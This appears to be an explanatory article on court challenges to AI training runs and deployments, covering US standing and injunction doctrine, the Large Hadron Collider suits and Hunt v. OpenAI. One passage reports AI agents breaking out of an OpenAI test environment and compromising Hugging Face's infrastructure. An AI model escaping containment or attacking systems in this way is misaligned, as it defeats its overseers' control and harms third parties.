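# Judicial Review of Large AI Training Runs and Deployments: Standing, Timing and Evidence

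## Background: training runs, deployments and what a court requires

Judicial review of AI training runs and deployments is the use of court proceedings to examine, delay or stop the training or release of an AI model. Courts have long dealt with requests to halt dams or naval exercises. A request to halt the training of a model raises further difficulties: the work happens in private data centres, it may finish before a judge has heard both sides, and some of its results are irreversible. Most of the litigation so far has been in the United States, and most of the relevant rules come from US law.

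A large AI model consists of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and later uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces the weights or trains them further. Deployment means making a trained model available for use, inside the company or to the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

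### The life of a large model

Planning starts well before training begins. The developer secures chips, electricity and buildings, gathers data and settles on the size of the model. Outsiders can follow much of the construction. The research organisation Epoch AI described in its *Impact Report 2025* using satellite and permit data to track computing capacity, power use and building timelines. An observer can use such data to estimate how much computing capacity a company will soon have, but not which model it will train or when. At this point the developer can still cancel the project and lose only money.

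The main training run comes next, and its length limits how long a court has to interrupt it. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), examined 38 frontier language models released after 2020 and found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year. According to an undated comment from Epoch under the online post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, recent large runs, such as that of Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Emberson and Edelman expect runs to stop getting longer because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that, past a certain length, a developer would get a better model by starting later. Their median estimate of the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months (with a range of 6.1 to 14.2), and on the current trend frontier runs will reach that length in about May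 2027. The estimate assumes that hardware and algorithms keep improving smoothly at historic rates. If it is roughly right, the time in which a court could interrupt a run may grow from about three months to about nine.

Outsiders see almost nothing of a training run. A data centre's power use may show that the chips are busy, but not what they are computing. In an analysis of how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier, Epoch AI noted that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement of a model. A potential plaintiff may therefore first hear of a run after it has ended. The developer can stop a run at any time. It saves copies of the weights at intervals, and can resume from the latest copy or delete them all. A pause leaves expensive chips idle unless the developer finds other work for them.

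After the main run, the developer tests the model and trains it further, for example to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. If the further training goes badly, the developer can return to the earlier weights. Outsiders usually learn the test results only when the developer or an invited evaluator publishes them.

A model under test can harm people outside the company developing it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how legal systems interrupt dangerous activities, describes how about 1,200 agents (copies of a model acting with tools and some independence) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later,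 and until then Hugging Face could not have named a defendant.

The developer may then use the model internally, for programming or research, before any customer has access. Outsiders again depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. The developer can withdraw the model from its staff, but it cannot easily trace and undo all the work the model has already done. If someone has stolen the weights, withdrawing the model does not affect the stolen copy.

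Public release is the most visible stage, and the developer can reverse it fairly easily as long as the model runs only on servers it controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with a global relaunch of Fable 5 on July 1. The withdrawal stopped use of the models but could not undo the effects of what users had already done with them.

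Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then keep a copy and run it on their own machines, and an order against the developer cannot recover those copies. Before publication, a court or regulator can at least order the developer to delete the weights. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has obtained deletion as a remedy against several companies.

### Two senses of judicial review

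Strictly, judicial review means a court's review of what a government does or fails to do. A plaintiff might argue that an agency granted a licence unlawfully or misread a statute, and the court decides whether the agency stayed within the law. More loosely, the term also covers suits that ask a court to restrain a developer directly. These suits don't challenge an official decision, so the plaintiff has to identify a legal duty that the developer owes, for example under consumer-protection law or the law of public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety).

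In the United States the looser kind of suit is often the only kind available. Opponents of a nuclear power plant can challenge its licence, but a company needs no such licence to train a model. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 recognises risks from frontier models, but Perez points to its section 3(c), which declines to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing them. He adds that Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no power to interrupt a system. A court therefore usually has no government decision to review when a company starts a training run.

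The government does make some decisions related to training runs and deployments. A data centre may need a permit for its generators, and the directive of June 2026 was a government action. An opponent of AI development could also sue the government for failing to regulate, but the law of standing makes such a suit difficult.

### Standing

Standing is the right to bring a given claim to a given court. Article III of the US Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and a dispute qualifies, as the Federal Judicial Center (the federal courts' research and education agency) explains, only if the plaintiff has a sufficient stake in it. The leading modern decision is the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which set out three requirements:

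- **Injury in fact:** a concrete and personal harm that has happened or is imminent.
- **Causation:** a link between the harm and the defendant's conduct, as opposed to the independent act of someone who is not before the court.
- **Redressability:** a likelihood, more than a speculative hope, that a favourable decision would cure or reduce the harm.

*Lujan* concerned a rule that exempted US-funded projects abroad from consultation about endangered species. Two members of a conservation group swore that they had visited the areas of such projects in Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to return. One of them, asked for a date, could say only that it would not be the next year. The Court assumed that the projects threatened the animals but still found no standing, because "some day" intentions did not make the members' own injury imminent. The case is relevant when a plaintiff argues that AI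 endangers everybody, because even a convincing account of a general danger does not establish how and when it would reach that plaintiff.

In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court also distinguished between plaintiffs whom the government regulates and plaintiffs who complain that it has not regulated someone else. Standing is ordinarily in little doubt for the first group. The second group must show "much more", because their injury depends on how the third party would respond to regulation. An AI developer ordered to stop can therefore usually challenge the order in federal court, while a member of the public who wants the government to issue such an order will struggle to establish standing.

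Suing the developer directly removes part of this problem, since the court's order would bind the company whose conduct is at issue, but redressability can still be hard to show. Four justices in *Lujan* observed that the US agency funding the Sri Lankan project supplied less than 10 per cent of the money, and that nobody had shown the project would stop or do less harm without it. A developer could similarly argue that its competitors would train a similar model anyway. This argument has force against a plaintiff who fears advanced AI in general, but much less against one who complains of something this particular company does, such as running turbines next door.

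In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court's majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to support standing. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a surveillance statute the day it was enacted, fearing that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. The majority counted five uncertain steps between the statute and any injury. The government would have to target those contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, obtain a special court's approval and succeed in collecting the communications, and the plaintiffs' own conversations would have to be among them. The plaintiffs did not know whom the government targeted. They had spent money on precautions, but the Court held that plaintiffs cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

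Four justices dissented in *Clapper*, and the majority acknowledged in a footnote that earlier cases had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so the standard leaves some room for argument. The decision is still a problem for anyone challenging a secret process. The plaintiffs argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. The Supreme Court answered that this was no reason to find standing, and that the premise was wrong in any case.

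### Ripeness and mootness

Ripeness requires that a dispute has developed far enough for a court to decide it. Judges consider whether the issues are fit for decision and how waiting would harm the parties. The doctrine overlaps with the rule that an injury must be imminent, which the Supreme Court said in *Lujan* reduces the risk of deciding a case "in which no injury would have occurred at all". A challenge to a model that a company is merely considering would probably fail on both grounds. The plaintiff also cannot file early and rely on later events, because federal jurisdiction ordinarily depends on the facts at the time of the complaint.

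A case can also become moot, which means it ends because a court can no longer give effective relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Mootness* explains that a live dispute must usually exist at every stage of the proceedings, including any appeal. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a small business challenged the award of government contracts to competitors. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the competitors had finished the work, so no court could order them to stop.

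The Court decided the case anyway, under an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The Federal Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, quoted the exception's two parts from *Kingdomware*: the challenged action must be too short for the courts to rule on its lawfulness before it ends, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same plaintiff will face the same action again. The Supreme Court treated two years as too short, and a training run of three months, or even nine, is well under that. The second part is harder to meet, because a developer can argue that its next model will differ in size, data and safeguards, and so will not be "the same action".

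The exception may also be weaker for a plaintiff who never asked for an emergency order. In *Kingdomware*, the Justice Department (2015) argued that the company's failure to seek one should not count against it, because the contracts ended on fixed dates and no stay "can prevent a fixed end date from arriving". A training run instead ends when the computation is complete, so an order halting the computation would keep the dispute alive, and a judge could fairly ask why the plaintiff did not request one.

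Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant does not end a case merely by stopping the conduct while free to resume it. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*, describes how the Supreme Court applied this rule in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre sued the FBI for placing him on the list of people barred from flying. The FBI then removed him, promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information", and asked for dismissal. The justices let the case continue. The defendant must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume the conduct, whether or not it repudiates what it did in the past. A developer that pauses a training run after receiving a complaint would carry the same burden. A developer that finishes the run would not, because it has nothing to resume, and the plaintiff would have to rely on the exception for short-lived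 disputes.

### Preliminary injunctions and the burden of proof

Because an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer than a training run, a plaintiff who wants to stop one needs a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. (Florida calls it a temporary injunction.) The federal test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must establish four things:

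1. that it is likely to succeed on the merits;
2. that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that a later award of money could not make good;
3. that the balance of equities, or hardships to each side, tips in its favour;
4. that an injunction is in the public interest.

Environmental groups in *Winter* wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because of its effects on whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had held that a strong case on the merits could support an injunction on the mere "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and held that the harm must be likely and the plaintiff must make a clear showing. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, favoured a sliding scale on which a very strong legal claim makes up for a lower likelihood of harm. But the groups lost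 mainly on the last two parts of the test, because the majority held that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any irreparable harm from the sonar.

The second requirement creates a dilemma for plaintiffs in AI cases. The gravest harms that people fear from frontier models would be irreparable, but few plaintiffs could show that a particular run will probably cause them. Plaintiffs can more easily prove harms such as lost licence fees, but money can often repair those. *Winter* leaves plaintiffs one argument. The Supreme Court thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A plaintiff could argue that training a model beyond any existing one is such an activity. But the Court made that remark in a case about a statute that requires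 federal agencies to study environmental effects, and no equivalent statute covers private training runs. The developer would respond by appealing to the public interest, and might invoke national security as the Navy did.

A court can restrict an activity without banning it. The trial judge in *Winter* first banned the sonar and later replaced the ban with six restrictions, of which the Navy challenged only two. A judge in an AI case could order the developer to preserve records or give notice before release, which would cost the developer far less than a halt. If the judge orders a halt, federal procedure generally requires the plaintiff to put up security to cover the defendant's losses in case the order proves wrongful. Most private plaintiffs might be unable to afford the security for a large training run.

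The evidence a plaintiff needs also changes as the suit advances. *Lujan* set out the sequence for standing. When the defendant moves to dismiss, general allegations of injury may suffice. At summary judgment, where a judge decides whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff must produce specific facts in sworn statements or other evidence. At trial, it must prove any disputed fact, in most civil cases by showing that the fact is more likely true than not. Discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, comes between the motion to dismiss and summary judgment. But a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction has to make its clear showing within weeks, usually before it has seen any of the defendant's internal documents.

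### State courts

Article III limits only federal courts, so state courts need not follow the federal standing rules. They apply their own constitutions, statutes and precedents, some of which allow suits by people whom a federal court would turn away. State law may also authorise an attorney general to sue on the public's behalf without showing a personal injury. Most states recognise a public-interest exception to mootness, which federal courts have not adopted.

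This explains much of how plaintiffs choose a court in AI litigation. A private citizen who sues in federal court, like the plaintiff in *Hunt v. OpenAI*, has to meet the standing requirements of *Lujan* and *Clapper*, but a state suing under its own statute in its own courts does not. A state court still requires a valid legal claim and evidence of harm before it restrains anyone, so the difference is mostly in who can sue.

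### A 100-day training run

Suppose a developer starts a 100-day training run on day 1 and announces it on day 10. On day 20 a resident with no connection to the company sues in federal court and serves the complaint, asking the judge to halt the training and bar the model's release. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure give the developer 21 days to respond, which brings the case to day 41. The developer will probably move to dismiss, and a ruling on that motion can take months. Discovery ordinarily waits until the parties have met to plan it, and the developer then has 30 days to answer a request for documents. On this schedule, the run is likely to end before the resident has any evidence from inside the company.

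The resident therefore asks for a preliminary injunction along with the complaint. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but an order issued without notice to the defendant expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In this example, the judge rules on the preliminary injunction on day 60, the developer releases the model through its own servers on day 160, and it publishes the weights on day 200.

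| Day | Event | Request to halt training | Request to bar release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Data centre visible, no run announced | Too early | Too early |
| 10 | Developer announces the run | Timely if training itself does the harm | Probably too early |
| 41 | Response to the complaint falls due | Timely, but only an interim order is fast enough | Probably too early |
| 60 | Judge rules on the injunction | Timely; 40 days of computation remain | Depends on release plans and test results |
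| 100 | Run ends, weights exist | Too late, unless the mootness exception applies | Increasingly timely |
| 160 | Release on the developer's servers | Too late | Late, but a court can order withdrawal |
| 200 | Publication of the weights | Too late | Too late to retrieve copies |

The kind of harm matters as much as the date. If the resident lives beside the data centre and breathes the exhaust of its generators, the injury exists on day 10 and the claim is ready. The same is true of an author whose books the developer is copying for the run. If the resident instead fears what the finished model might do, the claim on day 10 is much like the one in *Clapper*, because several things have to happen before the resident is harmed. The run has to produce a dangerous capability, the developer's tests have to miss it or its managers ignore it, and the model has to escape control or reach someone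 who misuses it, in a way that harms the resident. Each step becomes easier to assess as the run proceeds and testing begins. But by the time the evidence is good, the request to halt training may be moot, and the resident would have to challenge the model's release instead.

If the developer pauses on day 50 and asks the judge to dismiss the case, the rule on voluntary cessation helps the resident avoid dismissal, but it does not help after day 100. The resident can then invoke the exception for short-lived disputes only by showing a reasonable expectation of facing the same conduct again. If that succeeded, the court's ruling would apply to future runs and would not affect the existing weights.

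Assuming an announcement on day 10 also favors the resident. Developers often say nothing until training is over, in which case outsiders learn of the run too late to ask a court to stop it. Longer runs would help somewhat. A run of 8.6 months (about 260 days) would leave 200 days after the ruling on day 60, perhaps enough for an expedited appeal but hardly enough for discovery and a trial.

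## The Large Hadron Collider suits: asking a court to stop a feared catastrophe

Before anyone asked a court to halt an AI training run, a handful of people asked courts to halt the Large Hadron Collider, which they believed might destroy the Earth. The collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. It was built and is operated by CERN, an intergovernmental organisation that then had 20 European member states. No court decided whether the collider was dangerous, but the suits are the clearest examples of people going to court over a feared event that is very unlikely but would kill everyone.

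### The suit in Hawaii

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii on March 21, 2008, without a lawyer. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) describes them as a retired nuclear safety officer and a Spanish journalist. They alleged that collisions in the collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. They also alleged that a magnetic monopole, another hypothetical particle, might start a runaway reaction.

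CERN was hard to sue. *The Black Hole Case*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2009), explains that treaties give CERN immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland, and that a Swiss suit failed for that reason. Johnson thought an American court could have claimed jurisdiction over CERN because the project relied on computing centres in the United States. But Wagner and Sancho never properly served CERN with the complaint. That left the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the collider, as defendants.

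To sue the government, the plaintiffs had to allege that it had broken a law. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it undertakes "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Their suit was therefore a request for judicial review in the strict sense, and it depended on whether the collider counted as a federal action.

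In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor held on September 26 that U.S. involvement in the collider was not a major federal action, based on the agencies' funding and control. They had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and earlier courts had found no major federal action in a project with a 10 per cent federal share. She did not count money budgeted for future operations. The United States had a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council and no say in running the collider. The plaintiffs disputed its lack of control at the hearing but offered no substantive written evidence.

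Gillmor concluded that she had no jurisdiction and dismissed the entire action. She did not decide the government's other arguments, that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the case was moot. She accepted that scientists disagreed about the collider, but wrote that Congress had not enacted NEPA so that they could debate it in federal court, and that the debate belonged in the political process. A victory would have achieved little because, as Johnson notes, NEPA could only have required a pause while the agencies prepared their statement.

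Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on August 24 on a different ground, that he had no standing. Injury in fact requires a "credible threat of harm", and Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". He also failed on causation and redressability, because CERN controlled the collider and was not a party, so neither an impact statement nor an order against the US government would have changed what CERN did. The judges did not discuss the physics. Their memorandum is unpublished and not a precedent, so its value lies in showing how readily an appeals court applied *Lujan* to a claim of global catastrophe.

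The case lasted 29 months. The collider started up during that time, in September 2008, and, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), worked for nine days before breaking down. A faulty electrical connection, not a court order, delayed the first collisions by more than a year. By the time of the appeal ruling, CERN was running the machine at about half its full energy.

A plaintiff who sues an American AI company directly would avoid the difficulties Wagner had in reaching CERN, but would still have trouble showing injury in fact. The Ninth Circuit treated the lack of such an injury as enough on its own to end Wagner's case.

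### What the German court required

A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, asked the German courts to make the German government use its membership of CERN to limit the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached. She relied on the constitutional right to life and physical integrity, which obliges the state to protect people as well as to refrain from harming them. After losing in the administrative courts, she went to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).

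The BVerfG (2010) declined to accept her complaint, but its reasoning was far more favourable to such claims than the Ninth Circuit's. It did not require her to wait for a full trial, because a final judgment would probably have come only after the collider had reached the energy she feared, and if she was right, her loss would then have been permanent. The court also held that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. For harm on an apocalyptic scale, scientists must have "practically excluded" the possibility. If experts seriously discuss a comprehensible way such harm could occur, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions and hold back from contributing to the risk itself.

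The complainant lost because of what the court required her to explain. She had to show coherently that a danger existed in the first place, and it was not enough to cite isolated warnings or to demand that the government disprove them. The court set out several conditions:

- She had to engage with the arguments against her theory, at a level of expertise appropriate to an advanced science.
- Her supporting assumptions could not contradict the field's established knowledge. Some of hers had never appeared in a scientific publication, even in outline.
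- The chain of events had to be open to independent checking. She could not invent one for this particular experiment.
- The size of the feared harm did not excuse her from any of this.

The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted the court's conclusion that the complainant had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

The decision thus sets a very low threshold for probability but a demanding standard for explanation. The BVerfG distinguished the case from its earlier decisions on nuclear power, where everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it. It also left the government to weigh competing scientific views. Judges could check that the government had assessed the risk responsibly, but could not settle the scientific controversy.

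### A small probability of an immense loss

The American tests have no such sliding scale, and a calculation by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent shows why that matters. His paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) examined the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One group of physicists had reasoned that if RHIC's collisions could produce dangerous strangelets, natural collisions in space would produce them too, and these strangelets would destroy stars. The group used the observed rate of exploding stars to conclude that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

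Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population at the time:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

An expected number of deaths is an average weighted by probability. Kent defended using it by arguing that most people are averse to risk, so a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. He thought the US government would clearly never have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120. He also stressed that the figure is an upper bound. The true risk could be zero, and is zero if current physics is correct. But anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound allows.

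Suppose a judge must apply the *Winter* test, which requires that irreparable harm be likely, to two projects. Project A is certain to kill 120 people, while Project B carries a risk exactly at the bound.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the harm occurs | 120 | 6 billion |
| Probability of the harm | 100% | 0.000002% |
| Expected deaths | 120 | 120 |
| Most probable number of deaths | 120 | 0 |
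| Is irreparable harm likely? | Yes | No |

Project B fails the test. If "likely" means more probable than not, the risk would have to be 25 million times greater to pass. Even if a generous judge accepted a 1 per cent chance, it would have to be 500,000 times greater. Raising the number of possible victims would not change the result, because a court considers the severity of the harm only after finding that the harm is likely.

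Standing has the same effect for another reason. The figure of 120 comes from adding up the risk to everyone on Earth, but a federal plaintiff has to show a personal injury, so no individual can sue over the total. Each person's risk is 2 in 100 million, which Kent compares to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year.

Regulators of other hazards do take numbers of this kind seriously. Kent cites a British rule for nuclear waste sites that caps the annual risk of an accident that would typically kill a few people at one in a million. He calculated that, to be consistent with that rule, the annual risk of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 1,000 trillion. If future generations count, the limit would be ten million times stricter.

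Some American authority supports a more protective approach. Johnson relies on *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), in which a railway wanted to stop a mining company from removing the pillars that held up the ground beside its line. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The Sixth Circuit reversed, saying that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". That language helps a plaintiff like Wagner, but the facts are less helpful because the danger had an undisputed physical mechanism. The trial judge had found that some slipping of the ground was possible and even probable. The decision also predates the Supreme Court's ruling in *Winter* by 62 years.

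### When the safety argument may be wrong

A reported risk also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

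In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who finds the report's argument very solid might still give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and give the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in a million from a flawed argument. This is nearly all of the total risk, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the reported figure. With six billion people, the expected deaths rise from 6 to about 6,000.

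The assumed chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as leading ones. Some of the probabilities cited in the collider debate were too small for any human argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

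A second, independent safety argument reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. CERN's defenders had several arguments. They expected microscopic black holes to evaporate immediately. They also argued that any that lasted would be harmless, because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm, and very dense stars had survived them too. But these arguments rely on some of the same physics, so they are not fully independent.

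The weak point for a plaintiff is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. In the example, the figure of one in a thousand is only an assumption. If the probability were one in a billion, the flaw in the safety argument would hardly matter. A judge cannot derive this probability from a retraction rate, and a plaintiff cannot supply it without a credible account of the danger.

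### Judging the institution

Johnson accepted that a judge cannot resolve a dispute about black holes, and that almost every expert witness would have a personal stake in the outcome. He proposed that the court examine the people and institutions vouching for safety. The court would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, whether those responsible were credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or influence affected them.

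The history of collider safety contains plenty of evidence that a judge could understand. The first version of Brookhaven's safety report said that risk bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such statements, a revised version withdrew them and took no position on what risk was acceptable. Yet in 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the original version, and Kent knew of no effort to obtain new authorisation based on the revised one.

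CERN's own review is open to a different criticism, that it was not independent. The five physicists who wrote it, including Ellis and Giudice, all gave CERN's theory division as their address. Johnson recounts that John Ellis told a CERN audience he wanted "to provide the ammunition" for convincing others that the collider was safe, and that CERN's scientists left one of the mathematical objections raised by an outside critic, Rainer Plaga, unanswered. However, a German summary published by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology says that a committee of independent scientists reviewed the report and strongly supported it. A judge following Johnson's method would want to know who chose that committee and whether any member was assigned to find faults. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommended assigning one group to make the case for safety and another to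 attack it.

Evidence that a review was biased or careless bears on one term in Ord and colleagues' formula, the probability that the safety argument is flawed. It raises that probability, but it does little to show how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument were flawed, because an institution can have poor procedures and still be right.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) examines the law on what Johnson called catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards, in which a small trigger can release much larger forces and no later payment could make the person responsible bear the cost. American agencies that regulate others often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. But when an agency runs a dangerous experiment itself, hardly any law constrains it. Sovereign immunity blocks most suits against the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lifts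 that immunity only for damages after the event, and not for discretionary decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act mainly covers rulemaking and decisions in individual cases.

Johnson therefore proposed that courts hear private suits against federal agencies whose activities plausibly threaten such harm, and that judges review the agency's decision without deferring to it. He argued that politicians find it hard to take seriously a danger that sounds like science fiction. Agency scientists, he argued, are prone to misjudge the risks of their own projects because of self-interest and ordinary psychology, while a generalist judge has no career in the field to protect.

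### Objections

Johnson's proposal depends heavily on the word "plausibly". If a tiny probability of an enormous loss is enough, anyone can stop any project by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The BVerfG had the same worry when it refused to let people stop research projects with warnings tailored to each one. It required a coherent and testable mechanism before it would consider the size of the harm, which seems better than refusing to consider small probabilities at all. This requirement would exclude most invented dangers, but it might also exclude a real one that nobody yet understands well enough to explain.

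The German decision is also the strongest statement of the objection that judges lack the competence to decide such cases. Judges who cannot settle a scientific dispute have no standard for replacing the government's assessment with their own. Johnson replies that they can evaluate conduct and motives. This reply works best where a review was plainly careless, and less well where the procedures were decent but the experts still disagree, because the judge then has to choose between the experts. Johnson also assumes that an agency has made a self-interested decision about its own project, so his argument gives less support to overruling a regulator with nothing to gain.

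Stopping useful research also means losing its benefits. The BVerfG thought large experiments in basic science would become almost impossible if the state had to eliminate every conceivable risk. Kent conceded that his stricter limits might prevent some experiments, and that research might produce a discovery that saves many lives, which could partly offset a small risk of catastrophe. But he thought researchers rarely had to choose between proceeding and giving up. For RHIC, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bound on the risk first. A court could order a delay for that purpose, which would do much less harm to research than a ban.

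### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like CERN, an AI developer knows far more about its project than any outsider and largely assesses the danger itself. A judge who does not understand how a neural network works could still ask Johnson's questions about who tested the model, who paid them, and whether earlier assurances turned out to be wrong.

AI cases would differ from the collider suits mainly in what the experts believe. Collider physicists overwhelmingly denied any danger, and even the few dissenters claimed only that nobody had disproved their scenarios. Some AI developers, by contrast, say their technology could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". It concedes that these estimates come from expert judgement rather than statistical trials, but replies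 that risk managers often have nothing better. Under the German test, a plaintiff could at least point to a danger that leading people in the field discuss seriously, but would still have to explain how the harm would come about.

The American tests would still be hard to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge accepted a 1 per cent chance that frontier AI will kill six billion people. That is 60 million expected deaths, 500,000 times Kent's figure, and a court might well call it a substantial risk. But an outcome with a 1 per cent chance is not likely in the ordinary sense. The plaintiff would also be suing over one training run, while the estimate covers a whole technology. If the risk were spread evenly over 100 runs, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

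AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays. Physicists could argue that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, and use that record to calculate a limit on the risk. No natural process trains frontier models, so neither side can calculate a comparable limit. But a developer can test a model in stages, learning something from each. With the collider, as Johnson observed, a black hole might have grown unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time, so switching the machine on without incident would have proved little.

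A private company has no sovereign immunity, so an opponent of its training run does not need Johnson's 2016 reform to get into court. The opponent does need to show that the company is breaching a legal duty. Johnson found only a few cases in which American courts were willing to enjoin a danger simply because it was unreasonable, when no statute or regulation prohibited it.

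## Hunt v. OpenAI: a private citizen in federal court

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI on May 6, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, the same court that had received the collider suit seventeen years earlier. Like that suit, his sought to restrain a technology for everyone's sake, but it was directed at a private company. Representing himself, Hunt asked for an order keeping ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of the state until the company could demonstrate "comprehensive safety measures". On September 17, 134 days after he sued, the court dismissed his complaint for lack of standing, with leave to amend (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

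Hunt's request concerned deployment in one state. Even if he had won everything he asked for, OpenAI could have kept training models and selling them elsewhere.

### The complaint

Before suing, Hunt spent two years working with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to write the precautionary principle (acting before a harm materialises) into AI regulation, according to his Scientific American opinion article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The bills died soon after they were introduced. He presented the lawsuit as a request for a pause until OpenAI adopted measures that he said it had itself called for, including giving 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, as it had once promised, and following its own published plan for very advanced AI. He also wanted governance reforms, safeguards against election manipulation and protocols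 to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources.

The complaint made five claims under state law: public nuisance, three claims about OpenAI's products (defective design, failure to warn and negligent design), and a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine. That doctrine comes from a clause in the state constitution about conserving natural resources. Hunt brought the case in federal court under the rule that lets federal courts hear state-law claims when the parties are citizens of different states.

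The court examined the substance of only the public trust claim, and rejected that claim permanently. The constitutional clause binds "the State and its political subdivisions", and OpenAI is neither. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), Hunt had argued that Hawaii's courts had already built the necessary legal framework, and he pointed to the 2024 Nāwahine settlement. But that settlement ended a climate suit by young people against the state's transport department. Hunt replied that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them.

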